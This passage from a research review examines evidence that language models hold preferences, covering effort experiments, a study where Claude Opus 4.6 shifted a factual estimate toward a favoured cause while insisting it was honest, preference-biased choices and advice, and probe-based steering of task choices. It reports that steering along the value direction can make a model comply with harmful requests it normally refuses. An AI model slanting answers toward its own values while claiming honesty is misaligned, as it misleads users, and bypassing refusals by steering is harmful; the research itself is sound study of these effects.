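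Urging the models to try harder improved their text, even when a win would fund care at a children's hospital. Their ranking of the outcomes therefore did not drive them to do everything they could to bring about a good one. A perfect maximiser might also show no difference between the two outcomes, but it would write its best text for either if effort had no downside and both outcomes were better than none. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, though. A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, remarked that it is hard to put lives at stake in a writing task and keep the task realistic.

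*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' answers can change when the answer itself decides an outcome. In one task, a user asks how many spots all living giraffes have, and says that money will go to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side was the good one. In one run, where the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 revised its figure from 54 million to 48, then 41 and finally 36 million, while insisting that it was giving its honest answer.

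In most of these tasks, Betley and colleagues inferred the values from the bias, so those values cannot be credited with predicting it. One task avoids this circularity. They recorded which leisure activities each model said it preferred, and in a separate conversation asked it to pick at random between two activities for a user. The GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models picked their preferred activities more often. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) used a similar design. Six models had to take a side on a question and later gave advice on it in a new conversation. All six shifted their advice towards their own side, but by very different amounts.

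Preferences from a questionnaire predict some other behaviour, mostly where a model can favour an outcome through the content of its answer. The evidence that they affect effort is weaker. Zhou and Ackerman found no such effect, but in an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

### Steering choices from the inside

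Showing how a model arrives at its choices requires intervening on the network, as it did for the planning network that played Sokoban. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to complete. They fitted a utility to each task and trained a probe to predict these utilities from the models' activations. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A probe trained on a separate program's encoding of the same text predicted the utilities less accurately, so the models' activations contained more than a description of the task.

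A probe of this kind defines a direction in the model's activations. Gilg and colleagues tested this direction in Gemma by pushing the activations for one task along it and those for the other task the opposite way. As they varied the push, the chance that the model chose the first task went from about 1% to about 99%. A push of the same size in a random direction had no effect. The researchers chose the range of pushes after seeing the results, which may exaggerate the effect slightly, but the effect is far too large to be explained by that choice.

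Like the experiment in which an electrical current biased monkeys' choices between juices, this result suggests that something like a value signal contributes to the choice. The signal may be broader than a utility, though, because the same probe also distinguishes true statements from false ones, and steering the model along the probe's direction can make it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The signal could represent a general sense of what is good or fitting in the context, including which task is preferable.

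The preferences also depend on the character the model is playing. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, its ranking of tasks correlated slightly negatively with its usual ranking (−0.15). The probe was trained only on the usual character, but its readings for the evil character still correlated positively with that character's own ranking (0.24), and pushing along the same direction still controlled the choices. The characters therefore seem to have different preferences but share part of a mechanism. A utility function fitted to a model's default answers describes the default character, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the characters.

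The models in this experiment chose between tasks, not lotteries. The results are evidence that comparing values helps determine which task a model takes on, but the experiment did not test whether a model facing a risk weights those values by their probabilities and adds them up.
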